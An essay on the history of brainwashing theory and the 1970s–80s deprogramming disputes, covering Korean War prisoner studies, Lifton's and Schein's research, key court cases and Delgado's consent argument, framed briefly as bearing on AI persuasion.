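# Changing people's beliefs for their own good: the deprogramming dispute and AI persuasion

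## The dispute in outline and the origins of the brainwashing theory, 1950–1970

Deprogramming is an attempt, usually arranged by relatives and often involving confinement, to make someone give up a group's beliefs. It spread in the United States in the 1970s, when parents hired deprogrammers to talk their adult children out of new religious movements, the neutral name for groups that critics call cults. The parents relied on the brainwashing theory, the claim that psychological techniques can replace a person's beliefs against their will. They reasoned that if a group had done this to their son or daughter, forcing the beliefs out would restore the freedom the group had taken. Researchers and courts argued over this reasoning for decades.

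The underlying question is whether one party may change another person's beliefs for that person's good when the beliefs seem harmful or seem to have been implanted by someone else. The question now arises for AI as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment of AI risks by an international group of experts, concludes that AI-generated content can influence people as much as human-written content in experiments. It is unclear how much it matters that the persuader is an AI. A chatbot cannot physically confine people, and confinement was the worst feature of deprogramming. But it can hold the same conversation with millions of users, towards a goal that its developer chose and they may not know about.

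### Kinds of influence and kinds of consent

Rational persuasion gives a person honest reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. Therapy aims to relieve distress or illness, and may change a patient's beliefs in the process, with their agreement. Manipulation is influence that is hidden, deceives, or exploits weaknesses in judgment, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. Coercion uses force or threats so that refusing is not a real option. A single conversation can mix these, for example when a therapist argues with a patient or a jailer tells a prisoner the truth.

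Whether an intervention is acceptable also depends on who agreed to it. Valid consent requires capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. The law generally presumes that adults have it. A person gives prior consent by agreeing before the intervention, and retrospective consent by approving of it after their beliefs have changed. Proxy consent comes from someone else on the person's behalf, such as a parent for a small child or a guardian for an adult who lacks capacity.

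All three kinds of consent are difficult to apply when the aim is to change a belief. People rarely ask anyone to remove a conviction they hold, so prior consent tends to be missing when a would-be rescuer most wants to act. Proxy consent for an adult presupposes that the person lacks capacity, and a strange belief alone does not establish that. People give retrospective consent after the intervention has altered their thinking, so they could give it after a successful indoctrination as well as after a successful rescue. The early research on brainwashing contains real examples of this last problem.

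### Edward Hunter and the word "brainwashing"

The word "brainwashing" reached a wide American public in September 1950, three months into the Korean War, through a Miami newspaper article by the journalist Edward Hunter. Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America* recounts that Hunter described Mao Zedong's forces as using terrifying ancient techniques to turn Chinese people into mindless Communists, and that he took the name from the Mandarin *xi nao*, "wash brain".

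Hunter was not a disinterested reporter. He had worked in wartime intelligence and afterwards with the CIA, according to the historian Daniel Pick's *The history of brainwashing*, and the sociologist Massimo Introvigne's *Brainwashing* describes his journalism as a cover job for a CIA agent. Hunter also did not strictly invent the term. Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"*, searched newspaper databases and found examples from the beginning of 1950, in which "brain washing" meant publicly confessing one's faults under Chinese Communist rule. This older sense is much milder, because it refers to something a person does in front of others, under pressure, and leaves open what the person believes afterwards. American writers came to use the term for a process that the average person could not resist, a shift that the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Brainwashing* entry also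 describes.

People soon used the word "brainwashing" very loosely. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton noted that Southern segregationists attributed support for racial equality, including the Supreme Court's, to "left-wing brainwashing". Lifton thought the popular image of an irresistible, magical method was false, but that dropping the subject would be a mistake because the Chinese government was running a vast programme to change how people thought.

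### The prisoners of war

Americans worried most about their own soldiers. Some American prisoners in Korea made propaganda broadcasts, and some confessed to waging germ warfare. When the two sides exchanged prisoners in 1953, twenty-one Americans refused to go home. The Army sent psychiatrists and psychologists, including Army research psychologist Edgar Schein, to meet the men who did return.

Schein was less alarmed than the newspapers. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reported that the captors had combined intensive indoctrination with skilled methods of breaking up the prisoners' social structure. The indoctrination had little effect, but the social control produced collaboration, in most cases without any change of ideology.

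The totals also suggest that few prisoners were converted. About 4,400 American prisoners came home. The psychologist Julius Segal, who studied Army returnees, classed roughly 15 per cent of them as collaborators, 5 per cent as determined resisters and the rest as in between. He was classifying behaviour, and a man could collaborate to get food, to stay safe or to be left alone. The closest thing to a count of converts is the twenty-one who refused repatriation, and even that is probably too high, since some had reason to fear punishment at home. Most of the twenty-one had left China by 1966.

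In 1957 the psychologists I. E. Farber and Harry Harlow and the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West proposed an explanation that required no secret technique, which they called "debility, dependency and dread". Hunger, illness and exhaustion weakened the prisoner, who depended on the captor for food, sleep, medicine and company. The prisoner also feared pain, death and never going home. From time to time the captor eased the misery, and because relief tended to follow compliance, the prisoner learned to comply. This explains well why people sign statements, but much less well why they would go on believing them, because the pressure ends when the captor loses control of the prisoner.

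### Lifton's forty interviews

Lifton, who had served as an Air Force psychiatrist in the same repatriation, wanted to study people who had gone through the programme inside China, where it was far more intense. He stopped in Hong Kong in January 1954 and stayed seventeen months, interviewing twenty-five Westerners released from Chinese prisons, thirteen of them missionaries, and fifteen Chinese intellectuals who had gone through reform at universities or "revolutionary colleges". He spent fifteen to twenty hours with a typical Western subject, often within days of release. One of them, a French doctor whom Lifton calls Dr. Vincent, had spent three and a half years in prison and began by asking whether Lifton was on the people's side or the imperialists'.

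The programme had two parts, confession and re-education, which worked together in the case of Father Luca, a Catholic priest. Luca first insisted that his arrest was a mistake or a punishment for his faith. Under pressure he invented an elaborate story of espionage and partly came to believe it. He then confessed everything he could think of, and learned by trial and error which real events the officials wanted and how they wanted him to interpret them. His final confession, two short paragraphs long, named two "crimes" that Lifton concluded the officials had chosen at the start. They had put Luca through the long process because they wanted him to accuse himself sincerely.

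The officials regarded this as help. Lifton quotes a 1942 speech in which Mao compared correcting wrong thinking to an appendicitis operation, which a doctor performs to save the patient. Prisons had names such as "hospitals for ideological reform". Good intentions are therefore not enough to make belief change legitimate, since the people who ran this notorious programme also claimed them, and many seem to have been sincere.

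Fifteen of the twenty-five Westerners were openly confused about what they believed when they were released. The rest looked like either converts or resisters. Lifton followed up many of them three or four years later and judged that only one of the twenty-five had truly been converted. He had heard of one or perhaps two more among scores of other cases. Most of his subjects had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

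Lifton found that his subjects still felt fear and guilt, and had a picture of themselves that they could not entirely get rid of. More surprisingly, they consistently told him that the experience had also done them some good, and had left them more sensitive to other people and more confident. Lifton compared this to the well-being that people can feel after surviving other kinds of severe stress. The finding complicates the view that later gratitude amounts to permission, because a person can benefit from an ordeal that nobody had any right to inflict.

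From these interviews Lifton drew eight features of what he called ideological totalism, meaning an all-or-nothing belief system joined to an all-or-nothing way of treating people:

- **Milieu control.** The group controls what members hear and say, and as far as possible what they say to themselves.
- **Mystical manipulation.** Leaders stage experiences that seem to arise spontaneously, and justify this by a higher purpose.
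- **The demand for purity.** Everything is either absolutely good or absolutely evil. Since nobody can be pure enough, guilt and shame never end.
- **The cult of confession.** Members must expose their inner lives, and may have to confess to things they never did.
- **The "sacred science".** Nobody may question the doctrine, which leaders present as both moral truth and scientific fact.
- **Loading the language.** Stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" close off a line of thought before it starts. Lifton's name for such a phrase was the "thought-terminating cliché".
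- **Doctrine over person.** When experience conflicts with doctrine, members must reinterpret the experience, including their own memories.
- **The dispensing of existence.** The group decides who has a right to exist, and outsiders must convert or count as "nonpeople".

Lifton offered these as criteria for judging an environment, and they do not measure what happens to any particular person inside it. He warned that no environment is completely totalist and that many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs, so the list can be used to judge how closely an environment resembles thought reform, but it has no cut-off point. In a 1989 preface, he wrote that deprogrammers had later used the chapter in their work and that leaders of the groups they opposed had studied it to distance themselves from it.

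Lifton also distinguished four approaches to changing people. Coercion uses threats to make a person change. Exhortation is the argument that a moral person would change. Therapy offers relief to someone who wants to get well and is willing to follow a method. "Realization" offers challenging ideas to someone who wants to develop their potential. Thought reform drew on all four, but mostly on coercion and exhortation. Unlike those two, therapy and realization as Lifton describes them depend on the person's willingness, and this difference matters for consent.

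### Schein's three stages

Schein's later study, with Inge Schneier and Curtis Barker, examined American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned between 1950 and 1956. Some had crossed into Hong Kong saying that they had been spies and that their captors had treated them leniently, although there was no evidence of spying and the treatment had been brutal. One said of the punishment, "We are grateful for such light sentences." The researchers interviewed fifteen people, looking for subjects who had felt the full force of the programme and had either changed or resisted. They acknowledge that the sample was not representative.

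They explained the changes with a model from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, in which a belief stays stable because the forces supporting it balance the forces against it. For example, someone may believe that people must always put themselves first to survive. Admiration for a father who thought the same and memories of generosity that backfired may support the belief, while guilt and the wish for affection work against it. Small changes on either side cancel out. To change a belief lastingly, the person exerting influence has to take the other person through three stages.

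*Unfreezing* upsets the balance until the person feels a need to change. In the prisons this meant lost sleep, cold, chains and hours of forced standing, but the better-run prisons concentrated on removing social support. They withheld mail or passed on only bad news, planted informers, and had cellmates humiliate the prisoner day after day. *Changing* gives the person a new direction through information, arguments and people to imitate. Cellmates provided much of this, because many were further along in their own reform. *Refreezing* makes the new belief stable. The belief has to fit the rest of the personality, and people whose opinion the person values have to support it.

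This third stage helps explain why so little of the change lasted. China expelled the Americans soon after reforming them, and they went home to families and friends who supported their old beliefs. Almost everyone released from the mainland prisons had made some kind of confession. Many had confessed only to things that were technically true or had knowingly signed falsehoods to end the pressure, and some of those who signed falsehoods came home bitterly anti-Communist. A small number repeated their captors' views on arrival and gave them up within a few weeks to a year. A very small number kept some of their new attitudes for the three to five years the study covered. As far as Schein and colleagues could tell, even they had not transferred their basic loyalty to the Communists. They had moved somewhat to the left, but no further than many Americans who had never been imprisoned in China.

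When they reached the border, the prisoners who changed their minds twice approved of what had happened to them, but a year later they condemned it. They are the hard case for retrospective consent, because anyone who relies on later approval has to say which date counts and why. It seems reasonable to give more weight to the judgment people reach after they have been free for a while, with access to other information and other people.

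### From captives to people who could leave

These studies indicate that captors who control every part of a prisoner's life can usually get compliance, sometimes get sincere but short-lived belief, and very rarely get a conversion that survives release. Schein and colleagues preferred the term "coercive persuasion" to "brainwashing" because the prisoners faced intense persuasion in a situation they could not escape.

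Schein himself went partway toward applying the theory to people who could walk away. The last chapter of *Coercive Persuasion* extends the model to anyone whom "physical, social, or psychological forces" keep from leaving. Convents, mental hospitals and military academies also cut newcomers off from home, take away their clothes and possessions, and fill their days with routine. Schein meant the comparison to be morally neutral. It suggests that a group that doesn't lock people in might still exert a great deal of pressure, but also that the techniques alone cannot be what made the Chinese prisons wrong, since ordinary convents would then be wrong too.

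The main difficulty is with the phrase "psychological forces". Anyone can check whether a door is locked, but an inner force that keeps a person in a group is hard to tell from a wish to stay. Introvigne, a scholar of new religious movements who rejects the brainwashing theory outright, argues that its supporters settle the question by circular reasoning, concluding that a group brainwashes because nobody would otherwise accept such strange beliefs. This objection is strong against anyone who infers the technique from the belief, but weaker against someone with independent evidence, such as threats, confiscated passports or lies told to recruits.

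Lifton's Chinese subjects come closest to filling the gap in the evidence. They had gone through reform outside prison, and most had reached Hong Kong between 1948 and 1952, when educated people could still leave China without much trouble. Many left partly because they disliked the programme, so some people exposed to intense thought reform could still reject it and leave. The sample can't be used to estimate how many, because anyone the programme had won over would have stayed in China, where Lifton could not interview them.

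### Ewen Cameron in Montreal

Introvigne describes the CIA's MK-ULTRA programme as an attempt to reproduce the brainwashing it had accused the Communists of practising, and says the results were inconclusive. The programme funded Ewen Cameron, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association who directed the Allan Memorial Institute, McGill University's psychiatric hospital in Montreal. The money reached him between 1957 and 1960 through the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, a CIA front. In his preface, Schein thanks an official of the same society for his support and his knowledge of psychological warfare.

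Cameron had begun the work before the CIA money arrived, and presented it as treatment. He believed he could erase a patient's disordered patterns of thought and replace them with healthier ones. The first step, "depatterning", combined drug-induced sleep, sometimes for weeks, with electroshock at many times the usual intensity. This continued until patients no longer knew where they were, and some could not control their bladders. In the second step, "psychic driving", patients listened to short recorded messages repeated for many hours a day. Cameron compared the effect of the recordings to the breakdown of a person under continuous interrogation.

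Many of the patients had come to the hospital with depression or anxiety. They had agreed to see a psychiatrist, and some had signed general forms, but they had not agreed to an experiment in erasing and rebuilding their minds, because nobody told them about it. The experiment therefore fails the first condition in Lifton's description of therapy, that patients willingly follow a method they know about.

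Depatterning destroyed memories, and psychic driving did not build the healthier personality that was supposed to follow. Cameron left in 1964, and his successor stopped the treatment and ordered a follow-up study. The study, published in 1967, found that about 60 per cent of the former patients who answered a memory questionnaire still had gaps reaching back between six months and ten years before their treatment. The CIA settled a lawsuit by former patients for $750,000 in 1988. In 1992 the Canadian government offered $100,000 to each patient who had undergone full depatterning, without accepting legal liability, and at first paid 77 of them.

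## Deprogramming and court-ordered guardianship, 1971–1980

Ted Patrick, who invented deprogramming, had no training in psychology. He had left school in the tenth grade and worked in southern California as a community relations officer for Governor Ronald Reagan. In 1971 members of the Children of God, a communal Christian group, approached his son, and a week later a mother asked Patrick to help find her son, who had become involved with the same group. Patrick contacted other worried families, pretended to join the group to observe it, and founded a parents' committee. He soon gave up his job to remove people from such groups full time.

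Patrick's version of the brainwashing theory went far beyond the research on Chinese prisons. He claimed that recruiters used brain waves from their eyes and fingertips to hypnotise people without their knowledge, and that members could no longer reason and would respond only to force. The captors whom Lifton and Schein studied had total control over their prisoners, yet the changes they produced mostly faded, so Patrick was crediting street recruiters with more power than these captors had.

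The business grew quickly. Patrick said he had taken part in more than a thousand deprogrammings by 1976 and more than two thousand by 1980. Other people, many of whom he had trained, also took up the work. In 1976 he said his average fee was $1,500, mainly for expenses, and in 1979 he said it was $10,000. In *Deprogramming Members of Religious Sects* (1978), the lawyer John LeMoult reported that some deprogrammers charged as much as $25,000.

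### How a deprogramming worked

Much of what is known about the method comes from Patrick, who openly described his use of violence in his 1976 book *Let Our Children Go!* LeMoult drew on it, as did Terri Siegel in *Deprogramming Religious Cultists* (1978). Both opposed forced deprogramming, but on the physical details they often only repeated what Patrick had said.

The team first had to get hold of the person. Relatives might invent an illness or a death in the family to draw a member out of hiding, or the team might wait until the member was alone on a street. In Patrick's account of seizing a young man named Wes Lockwood, Lockwood's father threw him headfirst into a car. Lockwood got out, shouting "They're kidnapping me!" Patrick grabbed him by the crotch, squeezed until he doubled over, and shoved him into the back seat.

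The team then took the captive to a prepared place, such as an upstairs room with the windows nailed shut, the doors locked and the telephones removed. Patrick chose large guards to prevent escape. He told one captive, "I can stay here three, four months." The first phase often lasted only a few days, but some people were held for three weeks, and one woman said she escaped after seventy-five days.

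Days of argument followed, with little sleep. Former members, relatives and the deprogrammer questioned the captive about the leader's wealth, the parents' grief and contradictions in the group's teaching. According to Sylvia Buford, an associate of Patrick's, the deprogrammers aimed to discredit the leader and contrast the group's ideals with its conduct until the captive reached a breaking point. The captive would then begin to voice complaints about the group, and finally come to think as its opponent.

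Some deprogramming involved little argument. Patrick described a session with a twenty-year-old Hare Krishna devotee who protested that he was a legal adult and wanted to leave. Four relatives held him down while Patrick cut off the tuft of hair he wore for religious reasons. Patrick also slammed him against a wall, threatened to punch him and tore up a picture of his spiritual teacher. "Inside of an hour, he was out of it," Patrick wrote. The man may have stopped resisting because he was frightened, so this is poor evidence that he had reasoned his way out of a belief.

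Deprogrammers reported that the break often came suddenly. Lockwood described his own more than a year later, when he could hardly remember what had set it off beyond a dispute about a newspaper clipping. He began to cry without knowing why, and decided to pretend to give in so that he could escape later, but the pretence became real. Eventually, he said, "you've all unraveled to the same old person you were before". The next morning his father pressed him for information about another member. Lockwood feared that the deprogrammers would kidnap this man too, and he put his arms through a plate-glass window, badly cutting one arm. He later reconciled with his captors and testified against his former religious associates.

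A period of supervised recovery followed the break. Siegel describes people at this stage as docile and frightened. They spent time with former members, read material critical of the group and stayed away from anyone who might draw them back. A foundation in Tucson, Arizona, ran a centre for this purpose. According to LeMoult, some of the people there were still under court orders and could not leave. Deprogrammers considered supervision important because a break could be temporary. Kathe Crampton, whose abduction from a Seattle group called the Love Family was shown on national television, seemed to have given up her beliefs but soon returned to the group.

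Other captives never gave up their beliefs. Patrick tried to deprogram Wendy Helander, a member of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. She said her parents tricked her into coming to a house in Connecticut, where the session lasted fourteen hours. She said it ended only when she signed a statement allowing others to remove her from the church by force if she ever returned. She sued Patrick and won $5,000 in 1976. The judge, whom LeMoult quotes, wrote of "crude, callous, and brow-beating tactics".

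### The necessity defence

Seizing and confining an adult is normally a crime, so deprogrammers needed a legal excuse. One was necessity, which can excuse an otherwise criminal act if it prevented a greater, imminent harm and no lawful step would have done so. In a New York trial in 1973, Patrick offered the related defence of justification for his part in seizing a young man named Daniel Voll. LeMoult reports that the judge let the defence question and ridicule the beliefs of Voll's religious group, and the court acquitted Patrick. In December 1974 a judge in Seattle acquitted Patrick of kidnapping Crampton and compared him to someone who runs into the road to save a child from traffic.

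The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Anyone can see that an oncoming car is dangerous without judging the child's religion. A court has to decide how bad a religious group is before it can find that membership is an emergency, which is why Voll's beliefs ended up on trial along with Patrick. The defence also requires imminent harm, which is hard to show when a person has lived in a group for years in reasonable health. It did not protect Patrick reliably. California courts sentenced him to a year in prison in 1976, for holding a nineteen-year-old Hare Krishna convert, and again in 1980, for conspiracy, kidnapping and false imprisonment in another case.

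### Conservatorships

Parents could avoid this risk if a judge gave them control over their child before the deprogramming began. They tried other legal routes first. Helander's parents asked a court in Washington, D.C., to order the Unification Church to produce her, arguing that its leaders were restraining her through mind control. The judge heard psychiatrists on both sides and dismissed the petition in 1975 for lack of evidence. In New York, a grand jury indicted Hare Krishna leaders on charges of imprisoning members through mind control, and a judge threw out the indictment in March 1977.

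Conservatorship was more promising because the statutes were broad. A conservatorship is a court order giving one adult legal control over another who cannot manage their own affairs. California's law covered people with various disabilities and anyone who for any cause was "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". Similar wording had been in state law since 1891, and courts had mainly used it to protect the property of people who could no longer look after it. Parents now argued that the law covered recruits to new religious movements because designing persons had deceived them.

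Parents applied to courts for power to take their adult child into custody, to have the child examined by people the parents chose, who might be "lay persons", and to oppose any attempt to end the guardianship, including the child's own. Some judges granted these orders without hearing from the child. A deprogrammer could then confine and argue with the child as usual, but with a court's permission, which in effect stood in for the child's consent.

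### *Katz v. Superior Court*

The leading case on this practice was *Katz v. Superior Court*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1977. Five sets of parents had applied for temporary conservatorships over their adult children, Jacqueline Katz, Barbara Underwood, Leslie Brown, Jan Kaplan and John Hovard, who were all members of the Unification Church. The hearing in San Francisco lasted more than two weeks and produced almost 1,700 pages of transcript.

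The parents' lawyers said that the church had used food and sleep deprivation, isolation, fear and guilt, as captors had in the Korean War. Underwood's father testified that over four years his curious and critical daughter had become childlike, artificially cheerful and uninterested in anything outside the movement. He agreed that she looked healthy. Two former members described days that ran from seven in the morning until about one at night, during which members did everything as a group. One of the two directed the rehabilitation centre in Tucson where the parents hoped to send their children.

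A psychiatrist and a psychologist had jointly examined the five for the parents, in interviews of about 75 minutes each. The psychiatrist reported blunted emotion, moderate memory impairment, short attention spans and fixed smiles, and attributed these to coercive persuasion. He also said that Underwood was not psychotic and had no symptoms of a standard mental disorder. The psychologist had asked the five to draw pictures, which she thought resembled drawings by prisoners of war. She conceded that her findings did not fit any category in the standard diagnostic manual.

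All five testified that they wanted to keep the life they had chosen. Brown had once left the group and returned after four days of reflection. But they also testified that recruiters had approached them in the name of another organisation and mentioned Moon or the Unification Church only later. A psychiatrist on their side described coercive persuasion without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear as speculative theory. A psychologist gave each of them three tests that he said would reveal the symptoms found in prisoners of war, and he found no such symptoms.

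The trial judge granted all five orders on 24 March 1977 without stating what facts he had found. He later explained that he "could see the love here of a parent for his child" and did not have to look further. The parents' love had no bearing on whether their adult children could make their own decisions.

Four days later the appeal court barred the parents from using anyone to alter their children's religious beliefs while it considered the case. By 11 April, Underwood, Brown and Katz had nevertheless signed papers in their parents' custody accepting the conservatorships, and they withdrew from the appeal. Underwood's former lawyers told the court they could not establish whether she had signed freely. The court ruled for Kaplan and Hovard and set aside their conservatorship orders on three grounds.

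The first was that the phrase was too vague to apply "in the world of ideas", though the judges reasoned that deception might be measurable when someone loses money. They pointed out that advertising and television expose everyone to artful persuasion, and that there is no agreed religious truth against which to measure deception. A person looking for salvation could not know in advance whether the search might lead to being placed in someone else's custody.

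The second ground was that the law did not allow conservatorship even if the parents' account was true. Nobody had shown that the five could not obtain food, clothing and shelter. If coercive persuasion had made them ill, the parents had to use the state's mental health law, which had safeguards for people facing involuntary treatment. Bypassing those safeguards, the court wrote, would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". California's legislature had already narrowed the conservatorship statute, effective July 1977, to allow control over a person only if they could not meet their basic physical needs.

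The third was freedom of religion. The parents said the only issue was whether their children had lost the power to reason. The judges replied that a court deciding whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed someone's life would end up examining whether the faith was valid, which the First Amendment forbids. Unless believers were gravely disabled, the state could not take away their freedom and subject them to treatment.

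This last step is rather quick, because how someone came to hold a belief is a different question from whether the belief is true, and courts regularly examine how a person was influenced when relatives contest a will. But the two questions were hard to separate in this record. The experts inferred the pressure largely from the converts' manner and opinions, and Underwood's father relied on her loss of interest in everything except her religion, which is also what strong devotion looks like. The former members' testimony about sleep and isolation was better evidence, because it described what the group did. The court left open whether brainwashing was real. It said that reasonable people could differ over the theory, and that the experts' testimony, if believed, would have supported the trial judge's implied finding.

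After *Katz*, supporters of deprogramming needed new legislation. A Vermont Senate committee had already recommended, in January 1977, letting judges appoint temporary guardians without hearing the other side. New York's legislature went furthest, passing guardianship bills aimed at members of new religious movements in 1980 and 1981, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both because they violated religious and other constitutional freedoms. Similar proposals failed in several other states. When Pennsylvania legislators proposed investigating "pseudo-religious" groups, the state's Catholic Conference sympathised with the families but asked what would stop the legislators from proceeding against any other religion.

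### *Peterson v. Sorlien*

The Supreme Court of Minnesota's decision in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980) was more favourable to parents, even though the parents in the case had not obtained a court order. Susan Jungclaus Peterson was a twenty-one-year-old student who had joined The Way, a Christian group that raised money by selling taped courses. She had sold the car her father gave her and taken a waitressing job to fund her contributions, and her marks had fallen. On 24 May 1976 her father collected her from college and, instead of driving her home, took her to a house in Minneapolis where Kathy Mills, a deprogrammer, was waiting.

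He carried her kicking and screaming to a basement bedroom. She curled up on the bed, plugged her ears, cried and begged people to let her go. At one point she lunged at her father, who held her arms for perhaps half an hour. She testified that Mills told her that papers were ready to commit her to a state hospital if she would not cooperate.

By the third day she was friendly and talkative. She went roller-skating that Saturday, played softball in a park on Sunday, then flew to Ohio for a week with a former member of The Way. There she went for walks alone and spoke daily by phone with her fiancé, who was still in the group. When an FBI agent asked whether she was safe, she did not complain. On 9 June, sixteen days after the deprogramming began, her parents asked her to sign an agreement releasing them from liability. She refused, walked outside, waved down a police car, returned to The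 Way and later sued.

The jury rejected her claim of false imprisonment but found Mills and the owner of the house liable for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and awarded a total of $10,000 in punitive damages. On appeal, the majority held that she had stayed willingly for at least thirteen of the sixteen days, so only the first three remained in question.

The majority applied the brainwashing theory to those days. It reasoned that The Way's indoctrination might have impaired her ability to choose and that she had recovered this ability only after three days of deprogramming, so it treated her later agreement as decisive. The court then set a general rule that restricting an adult child's movement is not false imprisonment if the parents or their agents believe the child's judgment is impaired, they are trying to remove the child from what they reasonably believe is a cult, and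 the child "at some juncture assents". The majority said it did not endorse self-help and noted that some courts had used temporary guardianships instead.

Justice Wahl dissented on this point. False imprisonment requires an intention to confine someone, actual confinement and the person's awareness of it. A captor's good intentions are no defence. The father had admitted that his daughter did not go willingly, and even the trial judge had thought there was considerable room for doubt about the verdict on him. Wahl also cited a Michigan ruling that later consent does not apply retroactively to an earlier act. She wrote that parents were free to argue with their adult children, but if they used force, they risked failing and being sued by the child.

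Justice Otis objected that the rule applied based on a parent's belief, without a doctor or judge, and that it covered strangers acting for the parent. He pointed out that a person who "assents" while confined may be one who "yields or surrenders, possibly from exhaustion or fatigue". The ruling did not protect deprogrammers for long, even in Minnesota. In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), a federal judge in Minnesota directed a verdict of false imprisonment against a team that had seized another convert.

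### Richard Delgado's argument

The Minnesota majority took its description of indoctrination partly from a 1977 article by the law professor Richard Delgado, who gave the most careful legal argument for intervening. He compared joining a high-demand group to agreeing to a medical procedure, which requires both knowledge of what will happen and the capacity to weigh it. His argument can be set out in five steps:

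1. A person consents validly to joining only if they have capacity and knowledge of the group at the same time.
2. At first contact the recruit has capacity but lacks knowledge, because recruiters conceal what the group is and what it will demand.
3. The recruit learns these things only gradually, after isolation, lack of sleep, peer pressure and guilt have reduced their capacity.
4. The recruit therefore never has both together, and never gives informed consent.
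5. Since the recruit did not choose membership freely, the state may intervene without overriding a free choice.

The evidence is strongest for the second step. In *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (1984), Delgado wrote that recruiters hide that they are recruiting for a religion. The testimony of the five members in *Katz* largely supports this claim for the Unification Church, and even Delgado's critics accepted that some groups did this.

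The third step is much weaker. LeMoult, who wrote against deprogramming generally, argued that parents were alarmed by ordinary religious conversion, which the philosopher William James had described in 1902 as sudden, emotional and especially common among the young. LeMoult added that nobody had proved that the targeted groups physically held their members, and that the Constitution protects preaching, chanting and prayer as forms of speech. This is a good answer to the claim that a changed personality proves brainwashing, but it does not address deception, because someone who is free to leave may still have joined under false pretences.

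In *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, the psychologist Dick Anthony criticized Delgado for relying on popular books by journalists, magazine exposés, often unsworn testimony to the Vermont committee, and an article by a doctor whose son was a Hare Krishna member. Anthony found that Delgado cited almost no studies from social science journals, and said that most specialists disagreed with Delgado. He also argued that many converts were already looking for a group with firm answers and clear authority when they met one, and that most recruits to the Unification Church left on their own. Anthony preferred voluntary counselling that did not attack the person's religion.

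Anthony's criticism weakens Delgado's general claim more than any particular case. Anthony accepted that a few closed communities deceived recruits and controlled the information they received, and he thought the mass deaths at the People's Temple settlement in Guyana in 1978 showed that some public intervention was needed. A person can also have real motives for joining a group and still be misled about what it is. But if capacity varies between groups and between people, a judge needs evidence about the individual beyond the fact of membership.

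Long-standing members are a further problem for Delgado. The sociologist Thomas Robbins, in *Reconceptualizing Cults*, complained that Delgado paid little attention to the rights of committed devotees. Underwood had been in the Unification Church for four years and must have known a lot about its practices. To call her continued membership involuntary, Delgado would have to show that she had lacked capacity for most of that time, although her parents' own psychiatrist found no standard mental disorder. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins also noted that the theory was useful to its supporters because, once they described conversion as involuntary, they no longer had to explain why religious freedom did not protect it.

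The fifth step does not follow from the first four, even if they are right. Someone who joined a group without informed consent has a good claim to the missing information and to a chance to reconsider. Delgado proposed something much stronger, a hearing without the convert present that could lead to thirty days' confinement for deprogramming. Such confinement requires a finding that the person lacks capacity now and a reason to think forced argument will restore it. A rule requiring recruiters to identify themselves would address the second step directly, without confining converts.

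Delgado later tried an argument in which consent mattered less. His *Religious Totalism as Slavery* (1980–81) compared membership of the most controlling groups to slavery, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids even if the person agreed to it. The paper appeared in *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, an issue of the N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change that also carried a reply arguing that regulation on this basis would violate the constitutional protections for religion.

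### Can approval after the event count?

Delgado's own test counts against deprogramming. When seized, the captive refuses and has capacity, or at least nobody has shown otherwise. By the time the captive agrees, they have usually been through isolation, short sleep, group pressure and appeals to guilt, the conditions Delgado says destroy consent. Anyone who rejects a convert's consent because of these conditions has to be equally suspicious of the approval a deprogrammed person gives a few days later. The statement Helander said she signed to end her session, which was supposed to authorise a future removal, has the same defect.

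The *Peterson* majority answered that the intervention had restored her capacity, so her later agreement came from her real self. But its main evidence of recovery was that she had become cheerful, cooperative and "like her old self". If she had kept refusing, her refusal would have counted as a symptom under the same theory, so the test measured only whether she agreed. The majority also gave no reason to prefer what she thought in the second week to what she thought afterwards, when she had left the house and chosen to sue.

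Critics of deprogramming can wrongly dismiss people's gratitude to their deprogrammers, just as Patrick wrongly dismissed religious faith. LeMoult suggested that people who thanked their deprogrammers had taken on a new identity under pressure, and attacked their old religion because the new identity required it. That may be true of some of them, but if it explained every case, no one's gratitude could be taken seriously. Lockwood could have been right that he was himself again, even though he was captured violently.

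Later approval seems more trustworthy in medicine. Doctors may treat a delirious patient who is fighting them off, and the patient may thank them the next day. The treatment is justified by prior evidence of incapacity that did not depend on the patient's opinions, such as the patient not knowing where they were. The treatment is also aimed at a fever or an infection, so the patient's gratitude is a side effect. The whole purpose of a deprogramming is to change the person's opinions, so their gratitude shows that the method worked but not that it was justified.

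A person's later approval is evidence about whether deprogramming left them better off, especially if the approval lasts. It is also a good reason for them not to sue, since adults may give up their own claims. But it cannot have given the deprogrammers permission, because when they pushed someone into a car they did not know whether that person would later approve, like Lockwood, or object, like Helander.

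## What researchers found about joining, leaving and being deprogrammed, 1979–2001

Delgado's argument depended on a claim about what some groups did to recruits' minds, and many Americans already believed it. In January 1979, two months after the deaths at the People's Temple settlement in Guyana, a survey asked residents of Washington, D.C., about several religious movements, including an invented one. One in ten respondents said they had heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter viewed it unfavourably. The sociologist Eileen Barker adds in *Religious Movements* (1986) that almost a third would have accepted forcing members of such groups to rejoin their families. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* reports that, before Moon's trial for tax evasion, 43 per cent of 1,000 New York residents surveyed agreed that it takes brainwashing to move someone from organised religion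 to a cult.

Researchers split largely by profession over the brainwashing theory. Psychiatrists and psychologists who treated former members tended to support it, while most sociologists, who spent more time with current members and recruits, rejected it. Much of the disagreement arose because the two groups studied different people.

### The clinical case for brainwashing

The psychiatrist John Clark, who taught at Harvard, warned in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979 that joining certain groups could damage people's health. He judged about 40 per cent of his cases to be essentially normal. The rest had been disturbed and unhappy for years, and many had repeatedly looked for something to convert to. Clark thought the normal ones had converted either because a recruiter manipulated them aggressively or because they were going through an ordinary, painful stage of growing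 up. The second explanation doesn't require any special technique by the recruiter, so his figures don't show how many of his cases involved brainwashing.

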